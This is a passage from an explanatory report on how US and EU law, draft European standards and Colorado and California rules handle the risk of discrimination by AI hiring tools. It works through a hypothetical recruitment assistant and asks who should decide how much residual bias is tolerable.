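The critics have the better argument about the employer's burden under current law. The statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that. Congress added this wording in 1991 to overturn a 1989 ruling that had placed the burden of persuasion on workers. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, also weighs against the office's position, because the Supreme Court found a violation even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that the company's history of segregation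 made intent likely anyway.

Its demand for proof of causation is better founded. The statute already requires the claimant to show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and in a 2015 housing case the Supreme Court warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The Court could also adopt the office's whole reading. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers and scholars see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

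For now, the specialists interviewed there advise employers to keep measuring disparities, although some economists had already noticed fewer new clients asking for broad audits. A company that stops would have less to show a court if an applicant sued. One compliance lawyer noted that suits over current decisions may well be heard after President Trump has left office.

### The withdrawal of the guidelines

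The EEOC began to act on the opinion within weeks. On 30 June it rescinded two documents on voluntary affirmative action, according to Husch Blackwell. The law firm Seyfarth reported that in July Lucas cited the opinion at a commission meeting and indicated that a proposal on the 1978 guidelines would follow. By October, the proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

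According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList is a minor trade site, and its account needs confirmation from the commission or the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers the same day's meeting but doesn't mention the guidelines. An employer would also need to know when any rescission takes effect and whether the vote was on a final rule or a proposal.

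NPR does confirm another 2–1 vote that day, to end the annual reports in which large companies listed the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by type of job. Investigators had used the reports since 1966 to decide which employers to examine. Lucas argued that the reports raised constitutional concerns and that the agency could still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but would make it harder to prove. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have shown whom the assistant rejected, but an unusual mix of employees could have prompted an investigator to ask about rejected applicants.

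Rescinding the four-fifths rule would leave disparate impact liability in place, as TrustList notes. Judges could still use the ratio as a rule of thumb, and the significance tests come from court decisions that the EEOC can't repeal. But employers would lose their only official assurance, given in the guidelines, that federal agencies will generally not treat a ratio above 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. If the software company has promised its customers that the assistant "meets the four-fifths rule", it would then need to give its own reasons for choosing that threshold.

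## How the EU AI Act has residual risk judged

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks before selling it and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no figure for that judgement, whereas the American guidelines gave employers a ratio to check. This approach resembles the safety rules for machines or toys more than anti-discrimination law, which continues to apply alongside the Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a Californian company selling hiring software there would have the same duties as an Estonian one.

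### Why the recruitment assistant is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. One entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job adverts, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The assistant's ranking clearly falls under this entry.

The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares for an assessment that a person then makes. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling, so the software company cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision about whom to interview.

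The advert-writing tool would be harder to classify if the company sold it separately. It does not profile anyone, and writing an advert is different from targeting it at chosen people. But writing adverts is part of recruitment, and the Act introduces its recruitment examples with "in particular", so the list is not exhaustive. A provider that considers such a product exempt must document its reasons and register the product in an EU database. Lawmakers shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties.

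### How the provider judges the remaining risk

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must then estimate those risks, for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Under Article 9(5), the measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable".

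The Act does not define "acceptable" residual risk or specify who judges it. In practice the software company does, because it is the provider and the Act places the duty on the provider. For recruitment systems, the provider also checks its own compliance with the Act, without an outside inspector, and signs a declaration that it complies.

The company still can't accept any risk it likes, because Article 9(5) requires it to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Suppose it has set a limit of 200 women a year missing a shortlist because of their names, and estimates that 150 do. Averaging each CV's score over several substitute names would remove the effect of the applicant's name, though it would take more computation. Since this is feasible, the company would struggle to defend leaving the 150 cases, even though they are within its limit.

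Article 9(8) also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The rule bars a company from picking a flattering measure of fairness after seeing the results, but not from setting a lenient threshold beforehand.

Discrimination can be unlawful even if the provider judged the risk of it acceptable, so the limit of 200 would not protect the employer if a woman sued because she lost an interview over her name. The written limit might even help her by showing that the provider expected such cases.

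Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can also overrule the provider. Article 82 lets them demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights. A provider that breaches its duties under Article 9 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

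### Biased data and feedback loops

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. If the logistics firm hires in Estonia, a test set of American CVs would not meet that requirement.

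The software company can examine its own fine-tuning and test data, but the large AI developer holds the pretraining data. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider of the high-risk system needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added fines for breaching this duty. The software company could use the agreement to ask for bias test results and notice of model updates. It is unlikely to get the pretraining data, because the duty covers only what it needs to comply with the Act.

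Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The rule applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release. Suppose the assistant keeps learning from which applicants recruiters invite to interviews. Recruiters mostly look at the top of the list, so a suitable woman in 180th place gets no invitation, which then counts as evidence that her low ranking was correct. If the company instead retrained the assistant by hand every three months on the same invitations, it might fall outside this rule, but Article 10 would still require the company to examine those data.

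### What the logistics firm has to do

As deployer, the logistics firm must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell applicants that the firm is using it. The firm does not have to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and life and health insurance. A city council that used the assistant to hire drivers would need this assessment. The logistics firm would not need one for the same kind of hiring, but it would probably still need an impact assessment under data protection law.

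The council would have to describe how it will use the assistant, whom this could affect, what specific harms they face, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It would then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the 2026 amendments, it can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. The European Commission's AI Office already had to develop a template questionnaire for these assessments, and the template must now allow such references.

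Article 27 does not require the council to find the risk acceptable before deploying the system. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights that gives the assessment more weight by treating it as a decision point before deployment. The guide also calls for the people affected, or their representatives, to take part.

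### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release. The Commission was due to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but under the amendments it must instead issue guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Neither the Act nor the amendments specify how often a provider must compare men's and women's results.

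Providers also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths and injuries, but also breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can be reportable. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. An authority that receives a report of discrimination must then inform the equality body.

Reporting works better for physical injuries than for skewed rankings. A hospital knows when a device has injured a patient, but no single ranking shows that the assistant disadvantages women. The software company might learn of it only from thousands of results, and if it never compares groups, it may never become aware of anything to report. Even if it finds a gap caused by career breaks, it could argue that the gap is a breach only if the employer can't justify it.

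### The draft standard on risk management

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to turn the Act's duties into detailed procedures. Once the Commission cites one of the resulting harmonised standards in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it complies with the duties it covers. A provider may use another method, but then has to show that the method meets those duties.

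The draft that deals with residual risk is prEN 18228, which CEN-CENELEC published in May as *AI Risk Management* (2026). It requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risks, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider's management must adopt a policy for setting the criteria. The draft sets out separate processes for the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The provider evaluates both kinds of risk after taking its risk management measures.

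The separate overall evaluation can change the result. Suppose the software company sets these limits for a year:

| Harm | Estimated cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Women who miss a shortlist because of their names | 150 | 200 |
| People wrongly dropped because of a career break | 50 | 100 |
| Applicants whose CVs the assistant garbles | 100 | 150 |
| All three together | 300 | 250 |

Each risk is within its own limit, but together they exceed the overall limit, assuming nobody is counted in more than one row. Other harms are harder to add up. The company can't express a series of stereotyped adverts as a number of lost interviews, so its judgement of the overall risk will depend partly on how much weight it gives each kind of harm.

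A criterion can be objective without being strict, since a limit of 2,000 women is as measurable as a limit of 200. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, and an annex discusses such evidence for the criteria. Evidence can show how many women a limit would affect and what other products achieve, but evidence alone can't establish what number is acceptable.

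The draft also tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as what is generally accepted as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. The software company could probably leave out an experimental method of editing a model's internal representations, but it would have more trouble explaining why it ignored a correction that its competitors use routinely.

Annex C of the draft covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

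Such guidance is needed because the draft builds on product safety methods and takes some of its vocabulary from a medical device standard. A device maker can weigh a rare injury against the benefit to thousands of patients. Indirect discrimination law allows some weighing of this kind, but direct discrimination law mostly does not, even if cases are rare or the assistant saves recruiters a lot of time.

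National standards bodies have been collecting comments on the draft. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026) gives a comment period from 15 May to 14 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition, gives one from 11 September to 11 November. A formal vote would normally follow. But under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations can skip that vote if the response to the draft is positive, and leave the comments for the next version. The first version could then take effect without addressing critics' objections to the acceptability clauses.

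The process can also catch problems. According to ETUC's newsletter, another draft, on quality management, failed to win enough support from national members in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The version that later passed became the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal on 14 October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). That standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't settle how much bias may remain.

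### The draft standard on managing bias

A second draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It applies to bias from the data used to build or test a system and from design choices such as the algorithm. It was behind the risk management draft. In February 2026 its drafters aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, and the public comment period opened in October.

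According to the summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under this wording, if the specification reflects the manager's sincere preference for staff with unbroken careers, the resulting disadvantage to carers is arguably not unwanted. But Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, even if they are wanted.

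The rest of the sentence may narrow the gap. The draft "includes" unwanted bias, so it may also cover other kinds, and it places the phrase "in the context of the AI Act". A reader could conclude that bias likely to break the law always counts. The drafters could remove the doubt by saying so explicitly. Otherwise, a provider might follow the standard and still overlook a bias that Article 10 covers. The provider would then have no presumption of compliance on that point, because the presumption covers only what the standard covers.

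The drafting is hard to follow from outside because the committee's projects are confidential. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the standards and the national authorities were late, the amending regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices or toys. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028. The amendments delayed the duty to judge residual risk but did not change Article 9, which sets out that duty.

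If the software company first sells the assistant before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Until then, it can keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Replacing the underlying model would probably be a significant change, while rewording one sentence of the system prompt might not be. A company that knows its old version is biased would then have a reason to put off replacing the model, even though that is the more thorough fix, because it would bring the whole system under the Act. Anti-discrimination law has no exemption for older systems, so customers could still face lawsuits over the bias in the meantime.

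### Using sensitive data to find bias

The amendments also made it easier to obtain data on protected characteristics, which most deployers lack. EU data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a keeps this exception and adds a similar one for deployers of high-risk systems and for providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so the logistics firm could rely on it now. Sex and age are not special categories, so the firm doesn't need Article 4a to compare men with women.

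Processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The software company would have to explain why paired tests with invented CVs were not enough, and it could answer that such tests miss penalties for things like career breaks.

Another condition forbids sharing the data with other parties, so the software company's customers could not simply send it their applicants' ethnic origins. This makes it harder to pool results across employers, which the company would need to do to measure small gaps. Each customer might instead calculate totals by group and share only those, as long as the totals were too large to identify anyone.

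Users of the exception must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A company that wants to check a year later whether the bias has returned may therefore have to ask new applicants for their data. Article 4a states that it creates no obligation for the newly included organisations to look for bias.

### Chatbots and image generators outside high-risk uses

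Most uses of generative AI are not on the high-risk list, so Articles 9, 10 and 15 don't apply to them. Examples include asking a chatbot for a story about a nurse or an image generator for a picture of a manager. The provider must make clear that users are dealing with an AI system and mark generated content as artificial, but the Act doesn't require it to test whether the system shows nearly all managers as white men.

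The developer of the underlying model also has duties, but they don't require it to reduce any bias it finds. Its technical documentation must describe, where applicable, its methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data, and it must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do.

Lawmakers can impose stricter rules on general image generators. The amendments banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, the ban can apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It would not cover the sexualised images of Latina women that Zollo and colleagues got from Stable Diffusion, because those images don't show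 real people.

A general chatbot can become a high-risk system because of how somebody uses it. If the logistics firm replaced the assistant with a chatbot and had it rank applicants, the firm could be changing the chatbot's intended purpose. Article 25 would then treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that the software company had before. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by supplying documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. It would not have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could leave the firm to meet its duties without that help.

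### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act adds duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". These developers have to assess and mitigate risks that could spread widely through the economy or society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this.

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination is only among the examples they should consider when looking for other systemic risks. A developer can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it isn't a systemic risk for its model, and not assess it further.

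Discrimination arguably falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is limited to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because much weaker models also discriminate. But the definition also refers to effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and hundreds of hiring products may inherit the same bias from one model. A developer that treats discrimination as a systemic risk still sets its own criteria for how much of that risk is acceptable, much as the provider of a high-risk system does.

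### What equality bodies can demand

Equality bodies have already acted against biased algorithms without using the Act. Napolitano recounts that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way, and that France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a striking gender gap in who saw the adverts. Outsiders could detect this gap by placing adverts themselves, but they can't run a similar test by submitting CVs to an assistant that only employers can use.

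Article 77 lets these bodies request any information or documentation created or kept under the Act that they need for their work. For the assistant, this would include the company's test results and its acceptability criteria. An equality body investigating a complaint about career breaks could find out whether the company had measured the effect of such breaks, what limit it had set and whether it had tried a less discriminatory version.

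This right originally covered only documentation on the high-risk uses in Annex III. The 2026 amendments extended it to other information and other uses, but equality bodies now have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". The amending regulation sets no deadline in days. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

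If the documents don't show whether discrimination has occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system, and the authority must closely involve the equality body in the testing. This right matters most when a provider has tested too little, because the equality body could propose its own paired CVs, including ones with career breaks or written in Estonian. An equality body without statisticians would still need help designing such a test and interpreting the results.

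The authority the equality body has to approach depends on who built the system. A national authority supervises the software company's assistant because a different company developed the underlying model. If the large AI developer sold a recruitment assistant based on its own model, the AI Office in Brussels would supervise it under the amended Act, and the equality body would presumably have to send its requests there.

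The wider wording of Article 77 may give equality bodies little extra information about a general chatbot, because they can obtain only what the Act makes companies record, and the Act does not require companies to test a chatbot for stereotypes. Even for recruitment systems, companies need not have most of the useful documents before December 2027.

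## Who should decide how much risk is tolerable

The AI Act requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable, which assumes that some risk can be. Some critics reject this assumption, arguing that equality is a right and that nobody may therefore approve a known rate of violations in advance. If they are correct, there is little point in arguing over who should set the acceptable level.

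### Whether any level is tolerable

*The EU Should Regulate AI on the Basis of Rights, Not Risks* (2021), by Fanny Hidvegi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé of the campaign group Access Now, makes the critics' case that rights are not negotiable and that companies must respect them whatever the level of risk. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin earlier described rights as "trumps", which a person can use against a policy even if it benefits society as a whole. On this view, the software company's limit of 200 women is a plan to wrong up to 200 women a year, and faster hiring for everybody else can't make up for that.

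The opposing case starts from what happens without the software. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued that people discriminate too, often in ways that are hard to prove, whereas an algorithm forces its makers to be specific about their trade-offs. A company that refuses to set a tolerable level of discrimination still leaves whatever amount remains when it stops testing. Even a company that aims for zero has to decide how many trials without discrimination are enough, since no number of them can prove that the rate is zero.

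Suppose the logistics firm and the assistant's other customers went back to reading CVs by hand, and their recruiters wrongly dropped 210 out of 10,000 women because of their names, compared with 150 for the assistant. The assistant would wrongly drop 60 fewer women overall. But if the recruiters and the assistant make unrelated mistakes, only about three women would be wrongly dropped by both. The assistant would spare about 207 women whom the recruiters would have wrongly dropped, but would wrongly drop about 147 whom the recruiters would not have. Those 147 can fairly object that other people's gains don't compensate them.

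Much of the dispute comes from treating approval and liability as one decision. Approval to sell a system concerns its overall effects compared with the alternatives, while liability concerns whether somebody treated a particular person unlawfully. Authorities approve car models knowing that some of those cars will kill people, and the approval does not excuse a careless driver. Similarly, a regulator could let the company sell the assistant while each of the 150 women kept her full claim against the employer.

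The comparison with cars has a weakness, because people know when a car has hit them, while most of the 150 women would never find out they had been harmed. Liability would therefore compensate few of them, which makes the rights argument hard to answer where the company knows how to prevent the harm. For example, no effect of names on scores should be tolerated, since averaging scores over substitute names removes it. Setting a tolerated level is harder to avoid for harms that a test can't rule out, and for disparities that an employer may be able to justify, such as one caused by a relevant qualification.

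### Providers and the test of reasonableness

The software company knows its product better than any outsider. It can test a new prompt in an afternoon and set different limits for warehouse workers and surgeons. The AI Act and the draft standard on risk management both rely on this knowledge when they let the provider set the criteria for acceptable risk.

But the company earns money from every sale, while the applicants bear the loss if its limit is too lax. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), an American civil rights organisation, and eight other groups called it naive to assume that AI companies mainly want to give people the best and most accurate outputs. Competition may not protect applicants, because the company's customers are employers, and rejected applicants can't switch to a competitor.

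One answer is to let the provider decide first and have someone else review whether the decision was reasonable. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino proposed this in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They thought the Commission's original requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable if read narrowly, because a provider can nearly always do a little more. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". To explain what that would involve, they drew on the EU's rules for medical devices and on negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it.

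The calculation is easy for the effect of names. If 20,000 people apply in a year and the extra model runs cost two cents per CV, the company would pay €400 to prevent about 150 lost places on shortlists. That is less than €3 each, which no reasonable company would refuse to pay. Career breaks are harder. If finding the 50 women wrongly dropped over a break meant paying people to reread 4,000 rejected CVs at €5 each, the cost would be €400 per woman. Whether that is too much depends on what a lost interview is worth, and there is no figure for that in negligence law.

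A reasonableness standard also suits direct discrimination poorly, because an employer can't defend such discrimination by showing that preventing it would have been expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognise that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values. They want regulators to give detailed guidance on these judgements or take part in them, with meaningful input from the people affected. Lawmakers left the word "reasonably" out of the final Act.

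### Standards bodies

A standards committee could set one level of tolerable risk for the whole market, which would stop careless providers from undercutting careful ones. It can also draw on engineers from many companies and revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt examined this option in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). If the committees answered hard questions about fairness themselves, their democratic legitimacy would be doubtful, because technical discussions tend to exclude the public. They could instead record existing consensus, as one major standards organisation has usually done. But a consensus can be wrong, and where none exists, developers and users must decide. The draft standard on risk management comes close to this second pathway.

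Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards are made, arguing that a few large companies dominate the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's top court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in the later *Public.Resource.Org* case it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

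The European Commission replied that it requests the standards, monitors the work and assesses each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission regards standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity" and says it may not interfere in technical content that follows the rules and matches the law. When the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them.

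This defence leaves a gap when a standard covers discrimination, though it would work well for a standard on the strength of a bolt. The Commission checks a standard against the Act, and the Act says only that the risk must be acceptable. The Commission can therefore check whether a standard makes providers set criteria, but the Act gives it no basis for judging whether 200 women is too many. The greater openness that the Ombudsman called for in November 2026 would help outsiders see who wrote the clauses, but publishing the minutes would not give the committee a mandate to decide how much discrimination people should bear.

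The third pathway proposed by Laux and colleagues, "ethical disclosure by default", would leave that decision to people closer to each use rather than to the committee. Standards would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting to inform their judgement. The software company would publish its product's selection rates, error rates and limits, and the city council that wants to hire drivers could reject the product, though it would still need somebody who can interpret the results.

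### Regulators and equality bodies

A regulator can compare products, whereas each provider knows only its own results. If a regulator examined 30 recruitment assistants and found that applicants' names had no measurable effect on 20, it would know that such an effect is avoidable. It could also raise the required standard as the technology improved, without waiting for new legislation.

Equality bodies bring experience of how discrimination affects people. In *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) call on them to use their powers over complaints, inquiries, litigation and advice to prevent algorithmic discrimination as well as redress it, and to work closely with market surveillance authorities. They warn that organisations may deny that an automated system is "AI" to escape the EU AI Act, and urge equality bodies to interpret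 its definition of AI broadly, whatever technique the system uses. The guidelines focus on the public sector and, although the Council of Europe published them, do not represent its official opinion.

Many equality bodies lack the staff for this. Two EU directives of 2024 set minimum standards for their independence, resources and powers, and member states had until June 2026 to write them into national law. Equality bodies also help victims, which creates a second problem that money won't solve. A body that had approved the limit of 200 women would be in an awkward position if one of them asked for help in suing. It could avoid this by commenting publicly on a provider's criteria and leaving any approval to the market surveillance authority.

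Regulators are also open to political pressure. The EEOC enforced disparate impact law for decades, then started dismantling its own guidance after the June 2026 opinion. A limit on tolerable risk is harder to remove if it is written into a statute than if it exists only in an agency's guidelines, which can disappear with a change of government.

### Courts

Judges are more independent, and they hear from the person who was denied an interview. They can also order a company to hand over its test results. Courts are therefore well placed to protect individual claims, which people should still be able to bring after a system is approved for sale.

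Abiri and Towfigh doubt that anti-discrimination law can do much about discrimination by generative AI. In their account, the law assumes a specific decision, made by a specific entity, using identifiable criteria. With generative AI, the decision is a probabilistic output, several companies share the work, and billions of parameters replace the criteria. The law also compares a practice with a neutral baseline, but the model's default reflects the majority's culture. They conclude that the law has to regulate how models are made, including the composition of their data and the methods used to align them.

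The objection is much stronger for a chatbot's stories than for the recruitment assistant. A ranking for a vacancy is a specific decision, the employer relying on it is identifiable, and each applicant's treatment can be compared with that of the others. Regulating training data would still require somebody to decide how skewed the data may be.

A more practical drawback of courts as standard-setters is that they rule on past events, using evidence from the people who happened to sue. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and the judge has yet to decide whether its software discriminated. A company like Workday has to choose a limit on risk before its next release, and it would probably replace the model several times before a court had reviewed that limit.

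### The people who bear the risk

Applicants know things about the harm that engineers may not, such as how much a missed interview matters to someone whose residence permit depends on finding work. Laux and colleagues, Fraser and Bello y Villarino, and Anthis and colleagues all want affected people to have a say.

Applicants are hard to represent because they don't know one another and are applicants for only a few weeks. Existing institutions mostly represent people who already have jobs. In Germany, for example, an employer's works council, which the staff elect, must approve any guidelines on whom to recruit. Since 2021 the law has expressly applied this rule to guidelines drawn up with AI. A works council might object to penalising applicants for career breaks, but it could also favour applicants who resemble current staff.

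A vote among applicants could also leave a minority unprotected. If 95% of applicants spoke fluent English, they might accept an assistant that garbles other languages in return for faster replies. Affected people should therefore be able to demand stricter limits than the law sets, but a majority should not be able to waive protections that a minority needs. Equality bodies, disability organisations and migrants' groups could nominate people to a panel that reviews the criteria, and the company could pay the panel members for their time.

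### Legislatures and Colorado's change of course

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that when citizens reasonably disagree about rights, elected legislatures should normally settle the question, because this gives each citizen an equal voice. How much discrimination a hiring tool may cause is such a question. A legislature can also bind every company at once, and voters can remove its members. Critics usually object that statutes are slow and general, and that majorities neglect minorities. A legislature can partly answer this objection by defining what is never acceptable and letting others set the finer limits.

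Colorado tried to regulate the risk directly. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This resembled the reasonableness test that Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour, and courts would have had to decide how much residual risk it allowed, but the law was replaced before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the 2024 law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on revisions since 2024 and that the new bill had broad bipartisan support.

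The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, housing, credit and several other fields. It counts ranking as a form of influence, so it would cover the recruitment assistant's ranking. It probably would not cover the adverts, because it excludes advertising.

The software company would have to tell employers about the assistant's intended uses, known limitations and known risks, describe the kinds of data used to train it as far as it knows them, and notify them of important updates. The employer would have to announce that it uses the assistant and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, explain in plain language what role the assistant played. The applicant could then correct factual errors in her data, though not the score itself, and ask for a person to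 reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer would need the authority to change the decision, and would have to look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

None of these duties requires anyone to measure or reduce bias, and a duty to disclose only known risks again gives companies a reason not to test. The law also exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review, but in the experiments by Zollo and colleagues, summaries alone skewed a simulated manager's choices.

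The rules on liability are stronger. Both the developer and the employer can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, with fault divided according to each company's part in the violation. Complying with the new duties is no defence. A contract can't shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions to the other company, so the software company couldn't use its terms of sale to pass such costs to the logistics firm. In effect, Colorado has stopped trying to set a tolerable level of risk in advance and left the question to lawsuits.

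Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department kept the January date in its draft rules but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this promise is not binding. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a binding enforcement policy. It also asked for an analysis of the costs.

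Employers would be unwise to count on a delay to the new duties. In October, Mills (2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*) described enforcement as still suspended because of the lawsuit, but the April order that Scace describes concerned the 2024 law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026, *A view from DC*) still expected the new duties to start on 1 January.

### California and Connecticut

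California's new rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They are narrower in one respect, because they apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making. They could cover the logistics firm if it automatically rejected everyone outside the assistant's top 50, but not if a recruiter who understood the ranking reviewed it along with the CVs and had the authority to change the result. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's law has no minimum size.

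Where the rules apply, applicants must be able to opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. This lets each applicant decide what risk to accept. But an applicant can't judge the risk without knowing how the software treats people like her. The required notice, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, does not include measured differences between groups. An employer also doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works "without unlawfully discriminating". The employer would need test results to rely on that exception safely.

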